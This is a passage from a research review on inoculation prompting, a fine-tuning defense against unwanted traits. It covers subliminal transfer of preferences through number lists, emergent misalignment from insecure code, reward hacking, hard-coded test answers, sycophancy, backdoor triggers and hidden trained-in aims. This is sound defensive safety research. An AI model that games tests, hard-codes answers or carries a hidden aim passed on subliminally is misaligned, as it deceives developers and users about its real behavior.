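On average, training a model on its own typical outputs does not push it in any particular direction, though the filter makes this only approximately true. This leaves unexplained why a prompt to hate owls would shift the numbers in much the same way as a prompt to love them, if it does. Computing the loss on the number lists under each of the four prompts, before any training, would test whether it does and take little compute.

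Tan and colleagues describe these results as "preliminary signs of life", which seems right. They cover one animal and one model, and the preference rose by only 15 percentage points, so it is hard to compare the prompts that worked. Five hundred answers are enough to tell 25% from 10%, but they don't show how much the result would change with new number lists. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the random seed used to generate the lists mattered much more than the seed used in training. The test also counts only owls, so a model that had come to prefer hawks would look fully protected.

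### Entangled tokens

Tan and colleagues connect their result to an explanation that Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025, called token entanglement. A token is a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. To choose the next one, the model gives each token t a score

z_t = u_t · h,

where h is the model's internal state at that point and u_t is a fixed vector for the token. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in h, so the token vectors can't all be independent of one another. Some unrelated tokens end up with similar vectors.

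Nief and colleagues give "owl" and "087" as an example of such a pair. If a prompt about owls adds δu_owl to h, the score of "087" changes by δ(u_owl · u_087), which is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions. The teacher therefore writes "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to do the same shifts its state toward u_087, which also raises the score of "owl".

This agrees with the finding that the prompt has to mention owls, whether favorably or not. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "owl" from that of the broader concept, because the bird prompt omits the word and only weakly suggests the concept.

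Later research gives entanglement a smaller role. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning after excluding entangled tokens from the training data. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributes to the transfer in number lists but isn't the dominant cause. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that an animal and a number can be linked in several ways. For example, they may appear together in the model's outputs or have similar vectors, and evidence of one link doesn't establish the other.

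### A repetition with useful data

A student model learns no useful skill from random numbers, so the owl test can't show whether inoculation preserves one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used training data that could also teach math. They told a Qwen3 model to love owls, wolves or elephants and had it answer chat requests and olympiad math problems. After removing answers that mentioned the animal or related words, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 16,000 of the rest. Without a defense, the student named the teacher's animal 34% of the time, averaged over the three animals, and its math improved.

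This is surprising because the two models come from different companies. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that a simple preference crosses between models more easily than a complex one. In a separate experiment, they trained students on the outputs of 14 models with secret habits, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests. Students that shared the teacher's base model acknowledged the habit in 65% of answers to direct questions, compared with 18% for a smaller Llama model trained on the same data.

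For the animal preferences, they tried six training prompts, here in the owl version:

- the same generic assistant prompt as in the test
- the meaningless text "Lorem ipsum"
- a statement that the model loves animals in general
- "You love Hedwig", after the owl in the Harry Potter books
- "owl owl owl"
- a statement that the model loves owls

The student acquired less of the preference the more specifically the prompt identified it, and vague prompts did not suppress it. Math gains stayed about the same across prompts. Changing the training prompt was therefore not enough by itself to suppress the preference here, although Nief and colleagues found that smaller models were sensitive to system prompts.

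These results extend Tan and colleagues' finding to two more animals and a different pair of models. They only partly support the idea that the word "owl" is all that matters. "You love Hedwig" refers to an owl without using the word, and its weaker effect fits that idea. But if only the word mattered, "owl owl owl" should work as well as a full statement of the preference, and the full statement reportedly tended to work better.

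### Naming a trait that the data does not show

Identifying the unwanted trait in advance is harder here than with misleading cues, because nobody can tell from reading a list of numbers that a prompt should mention owls. Naming the right general category is not enough, since prompts about birds and about animals both failed. The prompt could be less specific for backdoors, where mentioning "an unusual token" worked almost as well as giving the exact trigger.

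Egan and colleagues consider this a major shortcoming of existing defenses, including inoculation. A developer who knew which trait to worry about could test the model for it, so the dangerous trait is one nobody has thought to look for.

Inoculation is easiest when the trait comes from an instruction the developer wrote. A company that generates training data with a chatbot told to be relentlessly cheerful can put the same instruction in the student's training prompts. This wouldn't help if the teacher had picked up a hidden aim during its own training. No one appears to have published a test of inoculation against a harmful trait passed on subliminally. Prasanna and colleagues considered using misaligned teachers, but the ones they trained had become too poor at math to teach it.

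Several other defenses don't require the developer to name the trait.

| Defense | Effect on the animal preference | Effect on math |
|---|---|---|
| Training 16 times on 1,000 examples instead of once on 16,000 (Prasanna and colleagues) | Fell from 34% to 2% | Gains preserved |
| Rewording the prompts in the data (Prasanna and colleagues) | Fell from 34% to 22% | 78% accuracy, against 77% without rewording |
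| Rewording the teacher's answers (Prasanna and colleagues) | Fell from 34% to 5% | Accuracy fell to 53% |
| Penalizing early departures from the original model (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | Average increase fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points | Average gain of 22.2 points, against 23.0 |

The last row comes from *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which trained five small models on worked solutions to math problems. Repeating a small dataset gave the best result in the table, but Prasanna and colleagues don't know why it works and are unsure whether it would stop a more complex trait from being passed on.

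Egan and colleagues try to discover the trait instead. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and compare how the weights change. The changes due to the task should differ between datasets, but the trait should alter the weights in much the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the contribution of directions in which the changes vary more between datasets.

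In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing this direction barely reduced task performance. The large changes that made the animal appear in answers to unrelated questions can also reveal the trait to someone who did not know what to look for. A developer could then name the animal in an inoculation prompt, although removing the direction would avoid a second round of training.

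## Choosing the prompt, and traits that cannot be separated

A developer who has identified the unwanted trait still has to word the inoculation prompt, and similar wordings can give very different protection. Wichers and colleagues propose writing several candidates, trying each on the model before fine-tuning, and training with the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. Testing a candidate requires only some sampled answers and no training run.

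### How well the rule works

To check the rule, they measured the elicitation strength of inoculation, neutral and unrelated prompts, and correlated it with how well each prompt worked in training.

| Task and model | Elicitation before training | Success after training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accuracy when the ambiance cue holds, minus accuracy when it is reversed | Accuracy with the cue reversed | 0.90 |
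| Forum replies, Qwen-2-7B base | Harassment score | Low harassment score | 0.69 |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with wrong users | Low agreement with wrong users | 0.57 |
| Coding, Mixtral Instruct | Rate of hard-coded answers | Rate of correct solutions | 0.57 |
| Coding, Qwen-2-7B base | Rate of hard-coded answers | Rate of correct solutions | None, as no prompt produced any hard-coding |

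Elicitation strength accounts for about 81% of the variation in success between prompts when the correlation is 0.90, and about a third when it is 0.57. Some of that third reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, which a developer can tell apart without a test.

On the sycophancy task, the rule worked better for rejecting prompts than for ranking them. Prompts that did not raise agreement before training gave no protection, but three prompts that raised it a great deal also gave little protection. On the coding task with Mixtral, the rule would have excluded a prompt that worked well. That prompt contained an example of a hard-coded solution instead of an instruction, and it produced no cheating before training.

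The rule doesn't help choose a prompt when none brings out the trait. Wichers and colleagues think this happened with Qwen-2-7B base on the coding task because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. That can't be the full explanation, since the same model responded to requests for insults in the forum experiment.

Riché and colleagues built a clearer case by training a model to answer in French written in a cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Before this training, the model could not write the cipher on request, and inoculation did not stop it from learning to. Inoculation also failed to suppress sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. The extra weights they used in place of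 a prompt prevented reliable use of the cipher and partly suppressed the sycophancy.

### A linear model of inoculation

The linear model that Wichers and colleagues sketch suggests why the rule should work. As with the toxic replies, d is the level of a trait that the training data rewards, e is the level that the inoculation prompt brings out before training, and k is the share of training's effect that carries over to the neutral prompt. Let b be the trait's level before training under a neutral prompt, with all levels scored from 0 to 100. The model then follows in three steps:

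1. Assume that training succeeds completely. With the inoculation prompt present, the trait ends at d, whatever the prompt says.
2. The trait started at e with that prompt, so training has changed it by d − e.
3. Under the neutral prompt the trait changes by k times as much, so it ends at b + k(d − e).

In plain fine-tuning, the training and test prompts are the same, so e equals b, k is 1, and the trait ends at d.

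Suppose a dataset comes from a tutor who gives many worked examples but is sarcastic. The developer wants the model to give worked examples without the sarcasm, so they train it with the prompt "Be sarcastic." Let k be 0.9.

| Trait | b | d | e | Level after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (unwanted) | 5 | 70 | 65 | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 |
| Worked examples (wanted) | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74 |
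| Worked examples, if the prompt also brought them out | 20 | 80 | 70 | 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29 |

The prompt already produces nearly all the sarcasm in the data, so training adds little more. The prompt has no effect on worked examples, so the model has to learn those and still gives them under a neutral prompt. The last row shows how the method can fail. If sarcastic answers happened to contain many worked examples, the prompt would supply both traits and the model would learn neither.

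Under the formula, the unwanted trait stays at or below its original level if e is at least d. The wanted trait reaches its full level if e is at most d − (d − b)/k. When k is 1, the inoculation prompt must therefore not raise the wanted trait. When k is 0.9, e for worked examples would have to be about 13, so the prompt would have to make them rarer than usual.

The selection rule uses only the first condition. According to the model, a developer should also check what each candidate does to the wanted trait, and reject prompts that bring it out. This check takes just as little compute, because the developer can estimate d from a single plain fine-tuning run and then compare any number of prompts without training on them.

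The formula also implies that a prompt can be too strong. If "Be sarcastic." brought out a sarcasm level of 75, training would lower sarcasm to 0.5, below where it started. Wichers and colleagues call this over-inoculation. It is harmless for sarcasm but could matter for a trait such as brevity, which most developers want in moderation. Conversely, a prompt that lowers a trait before training leaves more for training to add, and with k near 1 the trait ends up higher than after plain fine-tuning.

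### Brevity, playfulness and empathy

Wichers and colleagues experimented on GPT-4.1 mini with 3,372 instructions that people had written on the web. They had the model write responses with two requested traits, then fine-tuned it on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Each prompt ended with "Write a response." or, for inoculation, the same sentence with one adjective added, such as "Write a brief response." GPT-4.1 mini also scored the results from 0 to 100.

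The goal of the first test was to teach a model playfulness but not brevity. With inoculation, the model became almost as playful as with plain fine-tuning and picked up almost none of the brevity. The goal of the second test was to teach empathy but not playfulness. Inoculation prevented the playfulness, but the model did not learn empathy either.

The linear model explains the difference. A brief response is not especially likely to be playful, so training can still teach playfulness when the prompt asks for brevity. But when GPT-4.1 mini writes playfully, it also tends to write with more empathy, so asking for playfulness raised e for both traits, as in the last row of the invented example. A better-worded request might separate them, but only if GPT-4.1 mini can be playful without being more empathetic.

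To estimate k, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned four models, inoculating against each of the two traits in turn on both datasets. They scored each model on eight traits, including confidence, optimism and skepticism. For each of the 32 combinations of model and trait, they compared the change under the neutral prompt with the change under the inoculation prompt. The ratio was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

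This is good support for the model, but the conditions were favorable. The 32 points come from only four training runs, and the same language model wrote the responses, was trained on them and scored them. The training and test prompts also differed by only one word, so most of the training would be expected to carry over.

### Traits that disappear together

Evil advice and capital letters have no obvious connection, unlike playfulness and empathy, yet both disappeared when Grant and colleagues inoculated against evil with a single fixed prompt. They also varied the prompt, the number of prompts and the training procedure on the same data. The table shows how much of each trait remained, as a share of its level after training without inoculation.

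| Inoculation | Evil / capitals, loss on all text | Evil / capitals, loss on responses only | Evil / capitals, procedure of Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt asking for evil | 2% / 2% | 1% / 3% | 10% / 39% |
| One prompt asking for capitals | 18% / 2% | 26% / 2% | 79% / 1% |
| Three prompts asking for evil | 35% / 51% | 39% / 63% | Not tested |
| Three prompts asking for capitals | 80% / 1% | 85% / 1% | Not tested |

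When there were three prompts, each training example got one of them at random. The procedure in the last column also computes the loss on responses only, but it uses a learning rate ten times higher, trains fewer weights and makes one pass through the data instead of three.

The linear model does not predict the first row. A request for cruelty presumably doesn't make Qwen write in capitals, so e should be zero for capitals and Qwen should learn them almost fully. The formula gives 2% only if k is about 0.02. But neutral prompts and random facts let through at least 94% of the capitals by the end of training, which implies a k near 1. So k seems to depend on the prompt's content, whereas the linear model treats it as roughly constant.

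The length of training also matters. With three "evil" prompts and the loss computed on all text, 9% of the capitals remained after the first pass through the data, compared with 51% after the third. A developer who stopped after the first pass would greatly underestimate how selective inoculation becomes.

The choice of which tokens the loss covers made little difference to single prompts on this data, but it made a large difference on the capitalized Spanish task. When Grant and colleagues used the prompt "You always speak in Spanish.", the model retained 35% of the capitals with the loss on all text and 92% with the loss on responses only. It retained 98% with the full procedure of Tan and colleagues. The original Spanish answers were translated from English. When Qwen wrote the Spanish answers itself, retention fell to 3% with the loss on all text and 58% with the procedure of Tan and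 colleagues. Even with that procedure, the reverse inoculation was not selective, as a prompt to capitalize cut the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5. Tan and colleagues had reported that the same model kept speaking Spanish, and Grant and colleagues could not resolve the discrepancy.

Using several prompts protects the harmless trait but weakens the defense. On a separate sycophancy dataset, where plain fine-tuning produced a score of 94.1, Grant and colleagues tried nine prompts individually, and each held the score between 2.3 and 14.1. When they drew prompts at random from sets of three, four and five, the scores were 41.1, 52.6 and 79.5. Elicitation strength can't explain the higher scores, because a set of strong prompts is about as strong on average as its members. Grant and colleagues suspect that the prompt has to push training in a consistent direction from step to step.

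Dymkiewicz and colleagues keep a single inoculation prompt and protect the wanted trait with clean examples, which show that trait without the unwanted one. In their main tests, 5% of the data was clean. They repeated the clean examples to make up a quarter of training, gave them varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest. Averaged over six pairs of traits, this preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so part of the gain came from changing the prompt.

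The clean examples have to show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. When the researchers wanted French without capitals but used clean answers that were neither French nor capitalized, the model learned hardly any French. Letting flawed responses into the clean set brought back much of the unwanted trait, while leaving some clean responses among the inoculated ones had little effect on it. For empathy without playfulness, a developer could write a few replies that are kind but serious. It is unclear how well this would work, because none of the six pairs seems as closely linked as empathy and playfulness.

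### Sensitivity to single words

Tan and colleagues compared four short prompts while training GPT-4.1 on insecure code:

- "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
- "You are malicious."
- "You are an evil assistant."
- "You are evil."

The two prompts with the word "malicious" reduced emergent misalignment almost to zero. The two with only "evil" were less effective, and "You are evil." was much less effective. Few people would have predicted this from the meaning of the words. One possible reason is that secretly giving a user vulnerable code is a typical malicious act, while "evil" suggests something more theatrical. But it would be easy to invent a reason for the opposite result.

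This does not necessarily contradict the selection rule, because the two words may elicit different amounts of bad behavior from GPT-4.1 before training. If so, the rule would have picked the right one. Sampling answers under all four prompts would show whether they do. The change from "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" on the sycophancy task is stronger evidence against the rule, because Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation there and found that prompts with similar elicitation strength could perform very differently.

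More extreme wording does not reliably make a prompt work better either. Grant and colleagues tried six prompts, one of them very aggressive and written in capitals, on models that had already become evil. In three versions of this test, the aggressive prompt ranked first once, third once and last once. Forceful wording did help against toxic replies, so a prompt's effect on the model is a better guide than how strong it sounds to a person.

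### Where the linear model succeeds

The linear model works best for the misleading cue in the restaurant reviews. The correlation was high, and there is no obvious reason why a prompt stating that ambiance reviews score higher would improve the language model's reading of the text. The linear model also predicts toxicity fairly well, although it wrongly predicts that a strong enough prompt will leave a chat model more polite than it was before training.

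The formula works less well for sycophancy. It can't explain why some prompts that raised agreement before training failed to reduce it afterward, perhaps partly because a single score doesn't show how a prompt produces agreement.

Whether backdoors fit the formula depends on how the trait is defined. If the trait is misbehavior in general, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." should have protected GPT-4.1, since it calls for misbehavior, but it failed. If the trait is the difference between behavior with and without the trigger, that prompt has an e of about zero, which is consistent with its failure. This definition also fits the success of prompts that mention both an unusual token and malice. As noted earlier, the success of the vaguer prompt about "an unusual behaviour" is harder to explain.

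The linear model fails on the "hate owls" prompt. In the owl experiment, b was 10% and d was 25%. If a model told to hate owls never names them, so that e is zero, and k is 1, the formula predicts 10 + (25 − 0) = 35%, a stronger preference than with no inoculation. But in the experiment, the prompt prevented the preference.

This is probably because the first assumption does not hold for subliminal learning. Training on a list of numbers does not reward any particular answer about animals, so how well a prompt works should depend on how likely it makes the numbers.

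This suggests choosing a prompt instead by how much it lowers the loss on the training responses. Grant and colleagues found that, before training, their "evil" prompts lowered the average loss on evil answers from 3.703 to 3.358, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. A loss test could detect small changes that never show up in sampled answers, as may have happened with Qwen-2-7B base on the coding task. But it can't distinguish the two traits. On the capitalized Spanish data, the prompt with the lowest loss would probably ask for both Spanish and capitals, and a model trained with it might learn neither.

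## Whether any fixed training prompt would have the same effect

Advice on wording an inoculation prompt is based on the assumption that the prompt's meaning protects the model. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that part of the protection can come from merely changing the prompt between training and testing. Both also co-wrote the method's founding paper with Tan and colleagues.

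### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers train an inoculated model with one prompt and test it with another. In plain fine-tuning, the two prompts are usually the same.
2. A model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed feature of its training prompts, and show it less when that feature is missing.
3. Comparing inoculation with plain fine-tuning therefore changes two things at once, the meaning of the training prompt and whether it matches the test prompt. Part of the drop in the unwanted trait may come from the mismatch.
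4. A mismatch doesn't single out the unwanted trait. If it is responsible for much of the drop, the wanted trait should fall too.

The first step only describes the procedure, and backdoors are an extreme case of the second. The third is that a mismatch may contribute, so the open question is how much.

The fourth step suggests an ambiguous test. The wanted trait can also fall because the inoculation prompt brings it out, as happened when a request for playfulness kept GPT-4.1 mini from learning empathy. Training with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey, is a cleaner test. Riché and Warncke confirmed that their irrelevant prompts did not bring out the traits before training, so any suppression after training must come from something other than the prompt's meaning.

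Let P, R and I be the rates of the unwanted trait after plain fine-tuning, training with an irrelevant prompt, and inoculation. A rough estimate of the mismatch's share of the drop is (P − R) / (P − I). If the rates were 60%, 45% and 10%, the mismatch would account for 15 of the 50 percentage points, or 30%. This estimate assumes a model ties its behavior to an irrelevant sentence as readily as to an inoculation prompt, which may not be true.

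### Two styles in every reply

Riché and Warncke repeated seven setups from the two founding papers. In one, called trait distillation, they had a model write replies in two styles at once, then fine-tuned on about 10,000 of these replies. Each user message began with a short line. The neutral version was "Give a response to the following message:", and the inoculation prompt against playfulness asked for "a playful response" instead. In one training example, a user asks about criticisms of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and the reply, in French, compares understanding the novel to catching clouds by hand.

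The model that generated the training data was told to respond playfully and in French, but it used French only about three-quarters of the time, so even plain fine-tuning on that data could not teach a model to always write in French.

One version of the experiment was meant to teach French without playfulness, and another to teach poetic writing without skepticism. In both, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits, and a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both the unwanted trait and the wanted one. In a third version, where French was wanted and capital letters were unwanted, a fixed inoculation prompt removed nearly all the French.

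Asking for playfulness or capitals is unlikely to make a model write in French. Under the linear model that Wichers and colleagues proposed, French could then disappear only if k, the carry-over from training, were small. But in their experiment with styles, they had estimated k to be close to 1.

The size of the mismatch between training and test prompts also mattered. The neutral line used at test time differed from the request for playfulness by only one word. When Riché and Warncke removed the line, irrelevant prompts and inoculation prompts both suppressed the two traits completely. The objection predicts this result, because the test prompts then had none of the text that opened the training prompts.

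### Spanish and capitals again

Riché and Warncke got a different result when they repeated the test with capitalized Spanish. They trained models on math solutions, with the added prompts in the system prompt, and tested them on general chat requests preceded by "You are a helpful assistant." Irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait and, to the researchers' surprise, made the traits carry over better to chat. On new math problems, both traits stayed close to their maximum.

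A fixed inoculation prompt still suppressed both traits. A mismatch between training and test prompts can't alone explain this, because the irrelevant prompts also created a mismatch without having the same effect. The capitals in the evil persona experiments by Grant and colleagues followed the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that a model learns to ignore an irrelevant prompt, such as a sentence about honey, but treats an instruction relevant to its replies as a cue for everything in them. If so, testing an irrelevant prompt would underestimate how much of the model's behavior becomes tied to an inoculation prompt, and a small effect from the irrelevant prompt would not rule out the objection.

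### Narrow flaws and broad misalignment

Three more setups concern emergent misalignment. They train models on one each of bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the task well. In one reward hacking example, a user asks for a glossary and says they will grade it by the number of terms. The reply lists "Asset" and then "Financial Asset". In all three setups, Riché and Warncke treated the narrow flaw as the wanted trait and broad misalignment as the unwanted one.

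On the medical data, an irrelevant prompt, a chess player persona, partly reduced misalignment but did not reduce the bad advice. An irrelevant prompt also significantly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code. Qwen's default system prompt, which is neutral, names the model and its maker, then adds "You are a helpful assistant." Training on insecure code with this full prompt and testing with only its last sentence significantly reduced misalignment, compared with using only that sentence at both stages.

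The table gives the researchers' own ratings of how clearly each pattern appeared across the seven setups.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | One inoculation prompt reduces both traits | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait, sometimes with the unwanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
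| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Coding with hard-coded answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Forum replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

They also made a version of the medical data in which the answers cited sources, and treated citing as the wanted trait. Inoculation increased citations, but misalignment may itself reduce citing, as toxicity may have done in the forum experiment.

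### Thousands of rephrasings

If a model associates its traits with one sentence, varying the sentence should weaken the association. Riché and Warncke therefore replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with several thousand rephrasings. For the two smallest datasets, they used each wording at most twice.

In trait distillation this worked well. As the researchers increased the number of rephrasings, French and poetic writing returned, while capitals and skepticism stayed suppressed. They had expected both traits in each pair to rise, because a weaker tie should allow both to return. In the version with French and playfulness, most of the French came back, but playfulness rose only slightly.

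Results in the other setups were mostly less favorable. Rephrasing brought back both traits in the Spanish and capitals test. On the medical data, it restored most of the bad advice but left misalignment only slightly below its level after plain fine-tuning. It removed most of the protection against misalignment from reward hacking and all of the protection against misalignment from insecure code. Grant and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a much smaller scale in experiments with sets of three to five prompts.

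The return of the unwanted trait has two possible explanations. The fixed prompt may have worked mainly by giving the model a specific sentence to associate with the trait, in which case the original protection was partly an artifact of the test. Or varied wording may interfere with real inoculation, perhaps because the model learns more slowly to associate the request with the trait. Riché and Warncke consider rephrasing a useful probe but don't claim that it distinguishes between these explanations. They also don't know whether a different set of rephrasings would have done better.

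Rephrasing can't remove every pattern either, since all the versions ask for the same thing and a model can respond to that shared meaning. *Conditional misalignment* reports an experiment with data that led models to identify as Hitler, in which the inoculation prompt told them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. At test time, slight paraphrases with the same meaning brought the identification back, but the original wording without "well-known" or "20th-century" did not. Training with thousands of paraphrases could therefore leave the behavior linked to the prompt's meaning. Even the formatting markers around a system prompt can serve as a cue, so a model trained with varied system prompts may still behave differently with none.

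Another remedy is stratified inoculation, in which Dymkiewicz and colleagues leave the inoculation prompt off the clean examples.

### When the prompt describes the whole task

A separate problem arises when an inoculation prompt instructs the model to do everything the data would teach it. Suppose every training reply gives harmful medical advice, and the prompt tells the model to give such advice. If the model already complies well, the training loss starts low and has little room to fall, so the model learns almost nothing, good or bad. Its low rate of misalignment at test time can then be mistaken for successful inoculation, even though not training the model would have had the same result.

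Riché and Warncke think this affects one of their inoculation prompts in each of the three misalignment setups, and possibly one in the coding setup. On insecure code, the prompt that asked for insecure code worked, but the one that described general misalignment did not. Their result on this dataset therefore gives little evidence of selective learning. Tan and colleagues found that a general prompt about malice did work on insecure code, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Riché and Warncke used weaker models, which may partly explain the difference.

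In the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B base wrote more correct solutions after fine-tuning than before with two of the four inoculation prompts. It had evidently learned something from the bad examples, probably Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Without this result, the experiment would seem open to the same criticism, because its prompts ask for hard-coded answers and every training solution has one.

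The starting model may explain why learning continued. No inoculation prompt made Qwen-2-7B base hard-code answers before training, so much of the training data was still new to it. Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with a chat model, and one prompt made it hard-code answers frequently even before training. Training with that prompt suppressed the wanted coding skill. A prompt that works on a weak base model may therefore block learning altogether on a model that follows it well.

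### The controls in the original papers

Both founding papers tested whether any prompt would work as well. In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained with four instructions unrelated to cheating: use Python 3, avoid C#, write in lowercase and follow a Python style guide. All four did much worse than the inoculation prompts. The researchers concluded that using different prompts in training and testing does not explain their results.

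The Python 3 instruction is the most informative control because it closely copies one of the inoculation prompts. That prompt tells the model it will be judged on whether "your code makes the test below pass", even if the solution isn't general. The control changes the criterion to whether "your code is written in python 3", even if the code then fails in Python 2. The two create almost the same mismatch between training and test prompts and differ mainly in the behavior requested.

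Unrelated or wrongly targeted prompts also did worse than the working inoculation prompts in the restaurant review, sycophancy and toxicity experiments.

Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison on insecure code with GPT-4.1. A prompt that worked describes a model that writes code for users and adds that "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort". The placebo changes only the middle of its three sentences, to "You notice that users often ask you to write code." Neither the placebo nor a prompt consisting only of an odd trigger string prevented emergent misalignment.

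Their experiment with "You are Alice." controls for wording even more strictly. The sentence worked only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German, even though the second round of training, and therefore the mismatch, was the same in both cases.

A newer paper, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them pretrained on data selected to encourage good behavior. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that called for the trait protected the models more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which should not happen if the models had merely tied their misalignment to the prompt.

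### Why both sets of results can hold

An unrelated prompt can do much worse than an inoculation prompt and still reduce the unwanted trait somewhat, so the claims conflict less than they seem to. Riché and Warncke say that when inoculation prompting works well, it mainly involves real inoculation, and that the share due to the mismatch effect varies too much between setups for them to give a general figure.

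The amount of training may explain some of the variation. Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1 after fine-tuning on about 1,700 examples. Trait distillation used about 10,000 from the same collection of instructions, and its irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. A model may need many repetitions before it treats an arbitrary sentence as a cue, and the coding runs in the original paper, at about 50 to 200 steps, may have been too short. But dataset size made no clear difference in the Spanish and capitals test, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

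The two groups also used different kinds of irrelevant prompts. This probably matters in the forum experiment, but less in the coding experiment, where the Python 3 instruction is long and distinctive.

A comment under the post by Riché and Warncke suggests that a mismatch weakens side effects of the training data, such as broad misalignment after training on insecure code, before it weakens traits in the data itself, such as writing insecure code. This could explain why irrelevant prompts sometimes reduced misalignment without reducing the narrow flaw, and why they did not affect Spanish and capitals. It does not explain trait distillation, where both styles are in the data. It also fits poorly with the finding that the placebo and the trigger string did not reduce broad misalignment in GPT-4.1.

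Chance could explain some of the remaining differences. Each point in the repeated experiments comes from one random seed, and the researchers tried several irrelevant prompts, so if only one of them suppresses misalignment, that may be luck. Riché and Warncke also caution that they used weaker models, that many of their paired traits are correlated, and that they measured emergent misalignment differently from the original studies. The pattern across setups is therefore more convincing than the result for any single prompt.

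### What a convincing test needs

A test that separates these explanations needs several training conditions on the same data.

| Training prompt | What it helps measure |
|---|---|
| The same neutral prompt as in the test | How much of each trait the data teaches without a mismatch |
| A different neutral prompt | The effect of a small mismatch |
| Several irrelevant prompts, including a near-copy of the inoculation prompt | The effect of any fixed sentence |
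| The inoculation prompt | The combined effect of meaning and mismatch |
| Many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt | How much depends on one fixed wording |

For studies that can't include all five, Riché and Warncke recommend using one prompt for plain fine-tuning, another for inoculation and a third for testing. Plain fine-tuning then also has a mismatch between the training and test prompts, though it may not be the same size.

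Researchers also need to score both traits, test under several neutral prompts and check beforehand which traits each prompt brings out. Comparing every condition with the untrained model would reveal prompts that block learning, and running several seeds would show whether a difference is larger than the variation between runs. Each existing study has done only part of this. Riché and Warncke ran nearly all the training conditions but used one seed, while Wichers and colleagues generally averaged over at least five seeds but did not test rephrasings.

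## When the suppressed trait comes back

Tests of inoculation usually use a neutral prompt, but users write many other kinds, and some of these bring the trait back. This matters more when the prompt doesn't ask for the trait. Many models would insult someone if told to "Write a mean and disrespectful response", even without special training. But if a model does so after "Be concise.", the user didn't ask for the trait, and the developer may not find out until someone complains.

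Some prompts fall in between, such as "You tell it like it is", which asks for bluntness but which a model could take as permission to be rude. Comparing the trained model's responses with the untrained model's shows whether the wording alone explains the insults.

### Asking for the trait

Wichers and colleagues gave their models test prompts that called for the unwanted trait, and compared inoculated models with models that had plain fine-tuning.

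| Task and model | Test prompt | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B Instruct | States that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment | More reliance on the cue |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B Instruct | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | No significant difference |
| Forum replies, Qwen-2-7B base | Asks for a mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment |
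| Coding, Qwen-2-7B base and Mixtral Instruct | Asks for code that passes only the visible test | No significant difference |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-7B base | Asks for code that passes only the visible test | More hard-coded answers |

Inoculation made the request more effective in two of the six models. The restaurant result matters little in practice, because nobody who wants accurate scores would tell the model that ambiance reviews are better. The coding result is more worrying because the same Qwen2.5 model also followed other harmful instructions more often. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

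Their linear model implies that inoculation should usually have the opposite effect. Under the inoculation prompt, an inoculated model ends at d, the trait's level in the training data. Plain fine-tuning raises the trait from b to d under a neutral prompt. If a share k of that increase carries over to the inoculation prompt, the plain model ends at e + k(d − b) under that prompt, where e is the level the prompt brings out before training. With k close to 1, this is about d + (e − b), which is above d if the prompt raises the trait in the untrained model. The plain model should therefore show more of the trait when asked for it, as it did on the forum replies.

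The restaurant result would fit if k were much lower in that setting. Plain fine-tuning teaches Llama to use the cue without showing it the sentence about ambiance, so adding that sentence at test time may have little effect. The inoculated model, by contrast, saw the sentence with every training review. For sycophancy, a ceiling effect could hide a difference, since a direct instruction to agree can push false agreement very high, as in the Qwen3-8B comparison, where it reached 97.4%.

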